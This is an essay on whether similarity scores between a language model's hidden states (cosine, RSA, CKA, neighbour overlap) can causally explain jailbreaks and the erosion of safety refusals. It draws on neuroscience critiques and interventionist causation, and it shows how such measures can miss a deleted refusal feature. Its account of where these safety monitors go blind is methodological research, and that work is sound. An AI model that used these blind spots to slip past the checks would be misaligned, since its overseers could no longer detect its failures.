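# Can embedding similarity explain why AI safety behaviour fails?

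## What similarity measures compute and what a causal explanation needs

Large language models write text one piece at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece at each step. Developers put most of them through safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a nerve agent. These refusals sometimes fail. Users find wordings, called jailbreaks, that get the model to answer. A harmful request may succeed in a language with little training data even if the model would refuse it in English. Developers can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they retrain it on entirely harmless examples.

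To explain such failures, researchers often examine the lists of numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Embedding similarity is any score of how alike two of these lists are. Explanations that use it tend to claim that a jailbreak worked because the model's numbers for the disguised request were closer to those for harmless requests than to those for harmful ones. This may well be right, but a score can rise and fall with a failure without measuring anything that causes it, so a causal explanation needs more than the score.

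### Hidden states, layers and token positions

A model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every token position. The vector at one layer and one position is a hidden state, which researchers also call an embedding, an activation or a representation. The small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. Counting the input layer, a 128-token prompt produces 13 × 128 = 1,664 hidden states in this model and far more in current models.

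In models that write from left to right, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones. The state at the prompt's last token is therefore the only one that can reflect the whole request, and its final-layer version determines the first word of the answer. That makes it a natural choice for a safety study, but some researchers average over all tokens instead. Researchers also have to choose a layer, so "the embedding" of a prompt depends on both choices.

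### Four measures

Cosine similarity compares two vectors in the same space. It multiplies them coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products and divides by the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites.

Two models may not use their coordinates in the same way, or even have the same number of them, so the cosine between a state from one and a state from the other means little. We can instead compare how each model arranges the same inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), describes the usual set-up, which runs n inputs through both models and stacks each model's hidden states from one layer as the rows of a matrix, X for one model and Y for the other.

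Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each system, it tabulates the distance between every pair of inputs (a hundred inputs give 4,950 distances), then correlates one table with the other. The score is high if inputs that lie far apart in one system also lie far apart in the other. Researchers choose how to measure distance and which correlation to use. Rotating all the hidden states doesn't change the score if the distance is Euclidean, but it can if the distance is based on Pearson correlation, which the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues originally used.

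Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment, or CKA, for comparing neural networks. In its linear form, once each column of X and Y has had its mean subtracted, the formula is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This looks opaque, but Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, give a reading that makes it easy. Build for each model the table of dot products between every pair of inputs, treat each table as one long vector, and take the cosine between the two.

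Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap throws the distances away. For each input i, list its k nearest neighbours in X and its k nearest in Y, and count the names that appear on both lists:

overlap(X, Y) = average over all i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

The measure depends only on which items are neighbours, not on how near they are, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) uses this measure and argues that models of different kinds converge on similar representations as they grow. Its comparison of language models with vision models reached a score of 0.16.

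A score of 0.16 is about sixteen times chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two unrelated sets of states would score k/(n − 1) by chance, which is about 0.01 for k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,024 inputs. But 0.16 also means that about five in six neighbours differ between the models, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether to call that strong alignment. The score also depends on the set-up. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that it trivially approaches 1 as k approaches the size of the whole set.

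| Measure | Compares | Range | Changes that leave the score alone | Changes that can move it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | two hidden states | −1 to 1 | lengthening either vector; rotating both together | adding the same vector to both; stretching one coordinate |
| RSA (Euclidean distance, rank correlation) | two sets of states | −1 to 1 | rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling either set | stretching one coordinate |
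| Linear CKA | two sets of states | 0 to 1 | rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling either set | stretching one coordinate |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (neighbours by cosine) | two sets of states | 0 to 1 | rotating or uniformly scaling either set; anything that keeps every input's neighbours | shifting a set; stretching one coordinate |

Stretching a single coordinate can change all four scores without changing what a network does. Suppose the states X feed into a layer with weights W. For any invertible matrix A, replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the output exactly the same. Kornblith and colleagues considered requiring a measure to stay fixed under all such changes, but decided against it for two good reasons. Such a measure cannot distinguish one full-rank set of states from another once the vectors have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, and the course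 of training depends on how far each direction stretches. Because CKA does not stay fixed under all these changes, it can be below 1 for two networks that give the same output on every input.

### What a high cosine can hide

Suppose a toy model's hidden states have two coordinates, and the model refuses when the second is positive and complies when it is negative. Prompt A produces the state (100, 1) and prompt B produces (100, −1). The dot product of these states is 9,999 and each has a squared length of 10,001, so their cosine similarity is 0.9998. By this measure the prompts are practically identical, although the model refuses A and complies with B. The state (1, 1) also leads to a refusal, but its cosine similarity with A's state is only 0.71.

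Subtracting the mean of the two states, (100, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. That value is uninformative, because any two different vectors become exact opposites when their own mean is subtracted. In practice the mean has to come from a large reference sample of prompts. If that sample also averages about (100, 0), the large first coordinate is not specific to A or B, and removing it is justified.

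Real language models can resemble the toy model. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) sampled 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and, for each of four models (GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet), split each pair's cosine similarity into the contributions of the separate coordinates, u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). In two late layers of XLNet, one coordinate out of 768 contributed more than 99% of the average cosine. In XLNet's final layer, the top coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

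These "rogue dimensions", as Timkey and van Schijndel call them, also determine which pairs come out as more similar than others, whereas a large constant would only raise all cosines together. When a single coordinate was removed from BERT's second-to-last layer, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. In Word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the new cosines still explained 99.8% of the variance after the same change.

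The coordinates that dominate cosine similarity can have little effect on a model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how far the model's predicted word probabilities shifted. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant coordinates made almost no difference. The mismatch was milder in BERT, and zeroing a dominant coordinate often shifted the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one. The dominant coordinates seem to track mundane features such as full stops and the start of the text. In most layers of GPT-2, the average cosine between two tokens in first position is above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

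Subtracting the mean is not always enough to fix this. Suppose that, across prompts, the toy model's first coordinate has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50, and its second has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Centring turns the states (150, 1) and (150, −1) into (50, 1) and (50, −1), and their cosine is still 0.999. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation as well turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0. Timkey and van Schijndel found the same pattern in language models. Centring failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, while full standardisation brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity in nearly every layer they tried. Their four models are small and old by present standards, so the percentages may not hold for a current chatbot, but the same arithmetic applies and checking a model takes little work. *Anisotropy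 Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers one such test, which uses how lopsided a model's vectors are to tell whether cosine is reliable for it.

A more basic worry is that training may never have determined the cosine between two embeddings. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies simple recommender models, which hold a vector for every user and every item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two. Suppose a user has the vector (1, 1) and two films have (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions are 2 and 0, and the cosine between the films is 0. Multiplying the films' first coordinate by 10 and dividing the user's by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged but raises the cosine between the films to 0.98.

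All such rescalings are equally good solutions under one common training objective, and Steck and colleagues show that one of them can make the cosine between every pair of different items exactly zero. A second objective, which penalises the size of the user and item vectors separately, gives unique cosines, but whether they are useful is an open question. The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, which is plausible, but Timkey and van Schijndel's measurements are more direct evidence about language models.

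### Predicting, locating and causing a failure

A similarity score can support three quite different claims about a safety failure, and papers slide between them easily.

The most modest claim is that the similarity score, computed before the model answers, predicts which prompts will get past the model's safeguards. A developer could build an alarm on the score without taking a view about what causes the failures, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it.

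The layer where similarity drops need not be the layer where the failure arises. Suppose the states for a jailbreak and for its plain version stay close up to layer 13 and then separate. A small difference that matters may already be present in layer 5, in a coordinate that hardly affects the cosine, and the difference at layer 14 may be one of tone that has no bearing on refusal. Finding that states diverge somewhere in a failing run is also almost uninformative, because some difference is guaranteed. If a model refuses one prompt and answers another, and random sampling is not the cause, the two final states must differ, because the same weights turn both of them into words. Klabunde and colleagues make the matching point about pairs of models: if two models behave differently, their hidden states must differ at some layer (unless the final classification layer alone accounts for the behaviour),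 but hidden states can also differ when behaviour does not.

The strongest claim is that the property the score measures causes the failure. Anyone who says that a failure happened "because" of similarity is making this claim, which needs a different kind of evidence.

### Causes as things one could change

On the interventionist account of causation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward did much to develop, X causes Y if changing X from outside, in the right way, would change Y or its probability. Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to x by an intervention, which cuts X off from whatever normally determines it. For example, a storm is likely given that a barometer reads low. But given do(barometer reads low), where someone pushes the needle down by hand, the probability of a storm is just its ordinary probability, because air pressure drives both the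 needle and the weather, and pushing the needle disconnects it from air pressure.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists Woodward's conditions for intervening on X "in the right way". The intervention must take over control of X completely. It must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. Nothing that causes the intervention may affect Y by such a route either. The other causes of Y must keep the values they had. A drug trial without a placebo group breaks the second condition because taking a pill changes what people expect as well as what is in their blood, and the expectation alone may make them better.

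Researchers can overwrite any number in a model's hidden states during the computation and observe what the model writes next. They could therefore try setting the similarity to a new value and checking whether the model refuses.

Researchers cannot directly set the cosine between a network's states on two prompts, because they compute it from those states afterwards. The network does use dot products internally, for instance to select which earlier tokens in a prompt to draw on, but no part of it compares a jailbreak with a reference prompt from another run. Researchers can change the score only by changing the states, and many different changes give the same score.

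*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) illustrates this problem with a made-up medical example. Researchers find that total cholesterol is correlated with heart disease and recommend diets to lower it. They don't know that the total combines two substances, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. A "medium" total can mean high LDL with low HDL, which gives a 0.8 probability of heart disease, or low LDL with high HDL, which gives 0.1. The rate in the whole population works out at 0.48 on their figures, so setting total cholesterol to medium could greatly raise or greatly lower the risk, depending on how it is done. The question of what it does to the heart has no answer unless the method is specified. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. They add that a randomised trial would not reveal the ambiguity, because it would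 return one number that depended on the particular diet or drug, and nothing in the results would show that dependence.

The toy model has the same problem. Prompt B, which the model complies with, has the state (100, −1), and its cosine similarity with the refused prompt A is 0.9998. A researcher could raise the similarity to 0.99989 by changing B's state to either (100, 2.5) or (200, −1). The model refuses B at (100, 2.5) but still complies at (200, −1), because the second coordinate, which determines whether it refuses, is unchanged. Editing prompt A's state instead would also change the similarity, but it could not affect how the model handles B.

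A summary can still be a cause in some cases. In a second version of Spirtes and Scheines's example, a medium total cholesterol level leads to heart disease with probability 0.3 however it comes about, so the total has a determinate effect and can be called a cause of heart disease. Dong adds, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, that the verdict depends on the effect in question, since a manipulation can be ambiguous for heart disease and unambiguous for another outcome. A similarity score could likewise count as a cause of refusal if every route to a given score had the same effect on refusal, but that would be surprising for a cosine over hundreds or thousands of coordinates. A more promising candidate is a narrower feature of the hidden state that later layers do use, such as its component along a single direction. The score may then be a rough sign of that feature,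 as total cholesterol is of LDL.

### Five questions

How far a given similarity result gets towards a causal explanation depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Does the score predict failure on new data? A threshold that somebody tuned on fifty jailbreaks will separate those fifty. The test is whether it works on prompts, and preferably on kinds of attack, that played no part in choosing it.

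2. Does the result survive another measure, layer, token position or prompt set? Two models with 32 layers each offer 1,024 pairs of layers, and the best of 1,024 scores will look good even if the models have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling which input goes with which, recomputing the best score many times, and comparing the real one with that. When they applied such corrections to the evidence that models converge as they grow, the trend largely vanished for measures like CKA and held up for neighbour overlap, so the choice of measure had decided the conclusion.

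3. Does the study control for confounds, that is, for properties that vary together with the proposed cause and could produce the same result? Jailbreaks tend to be longer and odder than plain requests. Rare words are a problem as well: Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosines in BERT understate the similarity of frequent words relative to human judgement, so a gap between two groups of prompts may reflect vocabulary and not harmfulness. With CKA, wide hidden states and few inputs raise the score even between unrelated models. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) supplies versions of CKA and RSA that aim to strip out the similarity already present in the inputs.

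4. Does an intervention change the failure? The experiment should ideally run both ways, so that one edit restores refusal in a run that fails and the opposite edit breaks refusal in a run that works. A correlation, however strong and however well it replicates, does not answer this.

5. Does that intervention change only the proposed cause? An edit to a hidden state that stops a model from giving dangerous advice may have stopped it from writing sensible English. Retraining changes millions of weights at once, and the similarity score is only one of the things that move. A random edit of the same size makes a useful placebo. And if two edits bring the score to the same value but only one of them restores refusal, then the place to look for the cause is in what that edit changed and the other did not.

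## Brain comparisons: matching scores from networks that use different features

Neuroscientists have used RSA since 2008 to compare systems they cannot match part by part. Nobody knows which unit in an artificial network corresponds to which neuron in a monkey, and a brain scanner averages over many neurons. RSA avoids this problem because it uses only the distances within each system. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, list the comparisons this allows: between stages of processing, between models and brains, and between individuals and species.

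Networks trained to recognise objects scored well against inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the primate visual system, and researchers drew conclusions about how the brain works. Cichy and colleagues (2016) found that a network's distance tables matched tables from human brain recordings. They concluded that the brain's hierarchy of visual representations results from the demands of categorising objects. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, object to inferring a mechanism from a correlation between tables. In four studies, they built systems to work differently and tested whether RSA would reveal the difference.

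### Two functions and two sets of points

The simplest study uses points in a plane instead of pictures. Two systems turn every point into an internal vector, and the dot product between the vectors for points x and y is

System 1: exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

System 2: x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

In System 1, the dot product depends only on the distance between the points, with σ setting the scale. In System 2, it depends only on the angle between them, measured from the origin. System 1's internal vectors also have infinitely many coordinates, while System 2's have two.

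Dataset A has 100 points in two clusters, centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). The centres are 9.9 apart and their cosine is 0.25, while points within a cluster are close together and have cosines near 1. Distance and angle therefore sort the pairs in the same way, and the two tables correlate strongly. Dataset B has clusters centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centres are also 9.9 apart, but their cosine is 1. Two points in the lower cluster, such as (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), are only 2.1 apart but have a cosine of 0.47. The tables now correlate weakly, although neither system has changed.

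Dujmović and colleagues call the high score on dataset A a mimic effect, in which systems that transform their inputs in very different ways end up with similar geometries. The change from dataset A to dataset B is a modulation effect, in which the score between the same two systems depends on the stimuli. An RSA score therefore applies to two systems on a particular set of stimuli, and may differ on another set.

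### A network that looks at one pixel

The other three studies use images and rely on second-order confounds. An ordinary confound correlates with the category, like a green background in photographs of deer. A second-order confound also reproduces the distances between categories. For example, one system might register only how shiny objects are and another only their shape. Balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, and dogs and light bulbs differ in both, so the two systems can produce similar tables of distances without sharing any features.

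To create such a confound, Dujmović and colleagues trained VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They used its last convolutional layer to compute a 10 × 10 table of typical distances between categories. They then searched for ten positions in the image, one per category, and found a set whose distances from one another correlated with this table at above 0.9. If the network placed cats near dogs and far from ships, the cat position would tend to be near the dog position and far from the ship position. The researchers added one pixel to every photograph, at the position for its category, and trained another VGG-16 on the altered photographs.

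Accuracy tests confirmed that the two networks used different features. The normal network did equally well with and without the pixel. The pixel network classified photographs perfectly with it and performed near chance without it. Yet on photographs with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was close to the ceiling, about what two normally trained networks would get.

All these networks had earlier training on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, so the pixel network might have scored high because it kept its ordinary visual features and ignored them only in the final classification step. Two control networks are evidence against this. They learned from pixels whose positions were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the normal network's distances, and they depended on the pixel just as heavily. If leftover visual features explained the high score, the controls should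 have scored high too, but their scores were much lower. On photographs without the pixel, all three pixel networks scored low.

The next study replaced the normal network with recordings from the IT cortex of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories, including faces, fruits, chairs and planes. The confound was a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels, since networks struggled to learn from a single pixel with so few images. This time the patch networks started from random weights, so they had no ordinary visual features to use instead. When the distances between patch positions mirrored those between the monkeys' IT responses, a network that relied entirely on the patch matched IT cortex as well as a normally trained network did. Uncorrelated or negatively correlated positions gave significantly lower scores.

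The comparison is a little odd because the monkeys saw only the original images, not the patches. The main score also compares only 28 distances, one for each pair of categories, though the table for all 3,200 images gave qualitatively similar results.

So far the trick has required knowing the brain's distances and arranging the pixels to match. The last study did not use that knowledge to place the pixels. It used human IT responses to 92 images in six categories: human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, natural objects and artificial objects. The researchers placed the pixels by hand to follow the category hierarchy, with the animate categories close together and faces closer to faces than to bodies. Networks trained on five such arrangements scored as high against human IT cortex as a network trained on ordinary photographs. Placing the six pixels at random lowered the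 score significantly.

This is the most worrying result for real data, because many visual properties group objects into the same hierarchy. Cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship. A network that sorts by texture could therefore get a high similarity score with a brain that sorts by shape, even if nobody chose the images to produce that match.

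Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences of this kind are probable, which goes further than their evidence. They admit they have not shown that a confound is behind any published score, which would require finding the confound and removing it. But their experiments do establish that two systems can score highly whether or not they share features. Cross-validation and counterbalancing offer limited protection, because the confound is unknown and may run through the entire dataset. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a 2024 workshop paper by the same group, recommends manipulating the images to break the link between the competing features.

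### Similarity from the task schedule

An experiment's design can create similarity that doesn't come from the stimuli. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, analysed brain scans of people moving through a task with 16 states, each of which could lead only to certain others. In the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, RSA sorted the states into three groups that matched the structure of the task. When they put random noise through the same analysis, it produced a similarity table that explained 84% (± 12) of the variance in the real one, so the groups don't by themselves show that the region represents the task's structure.

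The bias enters before anyone computes a similarity. The blood signal peaks about six seconds after neurons fire, so the responses to successive states overlap, and researchers use regression to separate them. If X encodes the expected time course of each state, β the true response patterns and ε the noise, the estimated patterns are

β̂ = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

The experiment's schedule biases RSA because states whose time courses overlap get correlated errors, which make the states look more or less similar than they are. Cai and colleagues propose a Bayesian method that estimates the similarities directly from the raw recordings. The method greatly reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it when the signal is very weak.

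Hidden states in a language model contain no scanner noise, so this particular bias does not arise there. The check is still useful because, like shuffling the inputs, it shows what the analysis produces when there is nothing to find.

### Features that matter equally but differ in size

RSA can also miss a feature that a network uses all the time. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether four other inputs added up to an odd number. The networks learned to report both perfectly, even on new strings. In the layer just before the output, each feature determines one answer, but the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about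 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features first. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Networks can also compute hard features in more ways, which spreads the variance of those features over more dimensions. In one set of image experiments, however, networks with residual connections favoured shape even though colour was easier to learn.

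The effect on RSA is severe. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. In some cases, networks that computed hard features looked more similar to networks that computed only easy ones than to each other. Switching from Euclidean to cosine distance made little difference.

Interventions showed more clearly what the features do. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the network's typical state when a feature is present and when it is absent, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This could flip the network's answer about that feature on every test input without changing its answer about the other feature, unless the push along the hard feature's direction was extremely large. Smaller pushes were enough for the hard feature. It accounted for a twentieth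 of the variance, compared with half for the easy feature, but it controlled the network's answer about it just as fully.

Interventions can also miss causes, though. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually decide where to intervene by using regression, clustering or principal components, which favour high-variance features. They may therefore confirm that a high-variance feature is a cause and never test a low-variance one. Intervening strongly on one feature can also overwhelm others that normally contribute, making it look like the only cause.

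### Why a match leaves the mechanism open

Even if the stimuli were free of confounds and all features were equally large, several different mechanisms would fit the same RSA result. A mechanistic explanation of object recognition needs a model whose parts and activities correspond to those in the brain. In RSA, the researcher's choice of distance measure determines which properties of a response count. Correlation distance ignores the overall strength of the response, while Euclidean distance includes it. Choosing between them requires an assumption about whether later neurons use that strength to tell an animal from an object, and a high score does not show that the assumption is correct.

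The choice of distance measure can change the conclusion. Ramírez and colleagues (2014) studied how the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, encodes the angle at which a face is turned. With correlation distance, the data favoured the hypothesis that each neuron responds most strongly to a single view. With Euclidean distance, the data could not distinguish this hypothesis from a rival in which neurons respond alike to mirror-image views. Even with a fixed distance measure, many different sets of single-neuron responses produce the same geometry.

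This argument shows a limit of RSA on its own, but experiments could make the choice of distance less arbitrary. If researchers could change the overall strength of a response without changing its pattern, and recognition stayed the same, that would be a good reason to prefer correlation.

### What the replies rescue

RSA's developers distinguish geometry from mechanism. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen compare the method to peeling a layer off an onion because it discards which neuron does what and keeps only the distances, which are what matter to a later stage that reads out the whole population. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues add in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2023) that the full table of distances, suitably corrected for noise, captures the information available in any linear projection.

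This supports a claim about available information. If two systems have matching tables, they separate the same stimuli to similar degrees, and later stages could use that separation. But the systems may separate the stimuli by different features, and later stages may not use the separation at all. Dujmović and colleagues accept that ignoring individual neurons can be useful, but they object that RSA also ignores which properties of the stimulus produce the distances. One could reply that a representation is just a pattern of similarities, as some philosophers and psychologists hold. On that view, the pixel network does represent the photographs as the normal network does, but only as long as the photographs contain the pixel.

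Schütt and colleagues, whose co-authors include Kriegeskorte, address a different problem, which is that a result may hold only for the stimuli and subjects in the experiment. They treat the stimuli as a random sample from a larger population, redraw from them many times with replacement, and recompute the score each time to see how much it varies. Redrawing subjects and stimuli together counts the measurement noise three times, so they combine three estimates to cancel the surplus:

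corrected variance = 2 × (variance from redrawing subjects + variance from redrawing stimuli) − variance from redrawing both

Simulations with known answers and tests on real brain data confirmed that the conclusions generalise correctly. This addresses well whether a score holds up on new data, but it does not address a confound present throughout the population of stimuli. Dujmović and colleagues scored the pixel network on test photographs outside its training set, and it still scored near the ceiling.

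The most ambitious reply is that networks and brains match for a reason. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, start from the idea that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are for a network of a given size to solve it. Two systems that can both do a hard task should therefore be similar internally. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant shift turns one network's states into the other's, and strongly aligned if individual units match one to one, up to rescaling.

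The first theorem applies when two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers. It guarantees that at least m/d of the units in the earlier layer match, where d is the number of units in that layer and m is the fewest a network needs there to perform the task. If a task needs at least 600 of 768 units, at least 78% of them match. The proof relies on the bend in a unit's response. A common type of unit outputs zero until its input becomes positive, and then its output rises in a straight line. A linear map between the two networks can't remove that bend, so if the next layers also align, the bends must come from matching units. A further theorem shows that alignment at the last layer implies alignment at earlier ones, provided that the networks are minimal, which roughly means that they have no redundant units. Exceptions make up a vanishing fraction of all possible weight settings.

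If the assumptions hold, neuroscientists have a principled reason to expect real agreement between brains and networks that are both good at recognising objects. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real brains and networks are close to minimal, and whether training tends to lead networks to the exceptional cases. A larger gap is that the theorems show that a shared hard task leads to alignment, whereas interpreting an RSA score requires inferring shared features from the score. Finding a white patch is an easy task, so the theorems do not apply to the patch network and give no reason to think it would score badly.

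These results don't justify relying on raw RSA scores either. Duplicating a unit or stretching a coordinate can change the distances without changing the network's output. Yamins and Nayebi show that such task-irrelevant differences can dominate RSA and linear CKA unless researchers remove them first. They also prove that a near-perfect linear CKA score guarantees a close linear fit between two sets of states, but a linear fit on one set of inputs can still reflect a confound in those inputs.

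Language models bring two more complications. Most are transformers, and safety researchers often study the hidden states that pass between a transformer's layers, but the theory predicts only weak alignment for those states. Refusal also may not be a hard task in the required sense, since a model might be able to refuse most of the harmful requests in its training data by reacting to a few alarming words.

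### The same confounds in sets of prompts

Safety researchers typically compare a set of harmful prompts with a set of harmless ones, and the sets often differ in more than harm. Suppose one model's hidden states reflect only the topic of a prompt and another's reflect only whether the request is harmful. We test both models on two requests for help building a bomb and two for help seasoning a stew. Let the distance between two prompts be 0 if their hidden states match and 1 if they differ. In both models, the distance is 0 between the two bomb prompts and between the two stew prompts, and 1 for the four mixed pairs, so the RSA score is 1, the maximum.

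If we replace one bomb prompt with a question about the history of bomb disposal, and one stew prompt with a question about how to poison a stew, each topic then has one harmful and one harmless prompt, and the score drops to −0.5. The original prompts produced a mimic effect, and changing them produced a modulation effect that revealed it.

Realistic prompts also form a hierarchy of similarity. Requests for malware resemble requests for phishing emails more than they resemble requests for explosives, and all three may be far from requests for recipes. A model that responds to vocabulary could reproduce much of this structure without representing harm. Length and format can have the same effect. If the harmful prompts are one-line commands and the harmless ones are long, polite questions, a hidden state that registers length will separate them well. The format of fine-tuning examples can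 also be a confound.

The obvious remedy is to vary harm and topic independently, as in the revised set of four prompts, and to match length and format. This only removes confounds that somebody has thought of, and it doesn't correct for unequal variance. Suppose two models encode topic identically, but their judgements of harm agree no better than chance. Suppose also that topic and harm are the only features, that they vary independently, and that topic has ten times the variance of harm, as the easy feature had in the small networks. The linear CKA between the two models is then 10² / (10² + 1²), or 0.99.

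## CKA scores that do not track what a network does

In the last example, CKA was 0.99 because topic varied so much more than harm. Unequal variance can also make CKA misleading when a researcher compares a network with an edited copy of itself, even though the researcher knows exactly what the edit did. CKA can fall although the network behaves as before, or stay near 1 although the network has lost something its behaviour depends on.

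### One layer, two edits

Suppose a layer has two features that are uncorrelated across prompts and have a variance of 1 each, and the next layer adds them together. We multiply the first feature by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The next layer receives the same sum as before for every prompt, so the output cannot change. The features now have variances of 100 and 1, and their covariances with their old selves are 10 and 1, so

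CKA = (10² + 1²) / (√(1² + 1²) × √(100² + 1²)) = 101 / 141.4 = 0.71

In a layer with 100 such features, stretching one of them far enough would lower CKA to about 0.1. *Contravariance Theory* proves that duplicating features can also reduce linear CKA to zero between networks that compute the same function. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that adding strong noise that later layers ignore can reduce CKA to roughly √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions the original states occupy and P is the number of inputs. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.1.

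Now give the layer a topic feature with variance 100 and a refusal feature with variance 1, and suppose the model refuses when the refusal feature is high. We delete the refusal feature by setting it to its average on every prompt. The model can no longer tell which requests to refuse, yet

CKA = 100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) = 0.99995

*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) uses CKA to measure how far a chatbot's system prompt alters its hidden states, and counts a layer as altered if its average CKA falls below 0.95. It also proves that a small change to the states lowers CKA by at most an amount proportional to the square of the change's size, and presents this as robustness. That robustness is useful if small changes don't matter, but a change that affects refusal may be small, in which case no sensible threshold would flag it.

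Both results follow from the way CKA weights directions. A set of hidden states has principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the states vary along them. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA adds up the overlaps between the components of the two sets, with each overlap weighted by the product of the two variances. If the second set is a copy of the first with some components deleted, this reduces to

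CKA = √(sum of squared variances of the kept components / sum of squared variances of all components)

CKA squares the variance of each component, so small components barely affect the score, even when there are many of them. If 10 components each have a variance of 10 and another 758 each have a variance of 0.1, deleting the 758 removes 43% of the total variance but leaves CKA at 0.996.

### Deleting 97% of a layer's components

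In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) removed principal components, smallest first, from a layer of BERT, a language model with 768 coordinates per hidden state. They compared the trimmed states with the originals, using the typical distance between BERT models trained from different random seeds as the threshold for a noticeable difference. They also trained a probe on the trimmed states to tell positive from negative film reviews, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

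In BERT's last layer, the CKA distance did not exceed the distance between seeds until 97% of the components had been removed, leaving about 23. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%. Two other measures crossed their own thresholds earlier. Orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one set of states to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap, crossed its threshold with about 85% of the components removed, when the probe's accuracy was 70%. PWCCA crossed its threshold with about 55% removed, when the probe's accuracy was 75%. PWCCA is based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for the directions in two sets of states that correlate best.

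In *Normalized Space Alignment*, Ebadulla, Gulati and Singh (2024) introduced a new measure and repeated the test on an image network. With CKA, the test required removing 99% of the components, compared with about 90% with the new measure.

The probe shows that the trimmed states have lost information, but the researchers did not continue running the model from them, so we don't know what BERT would have written. Their larger comparison comes closer to testing behaviour. For each measure, they checked whether sets of states further from a high-performing reference also differed more from it in performance. The table gives the rank correlations for BERT, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

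| What varied | Performance | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| Training seed and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
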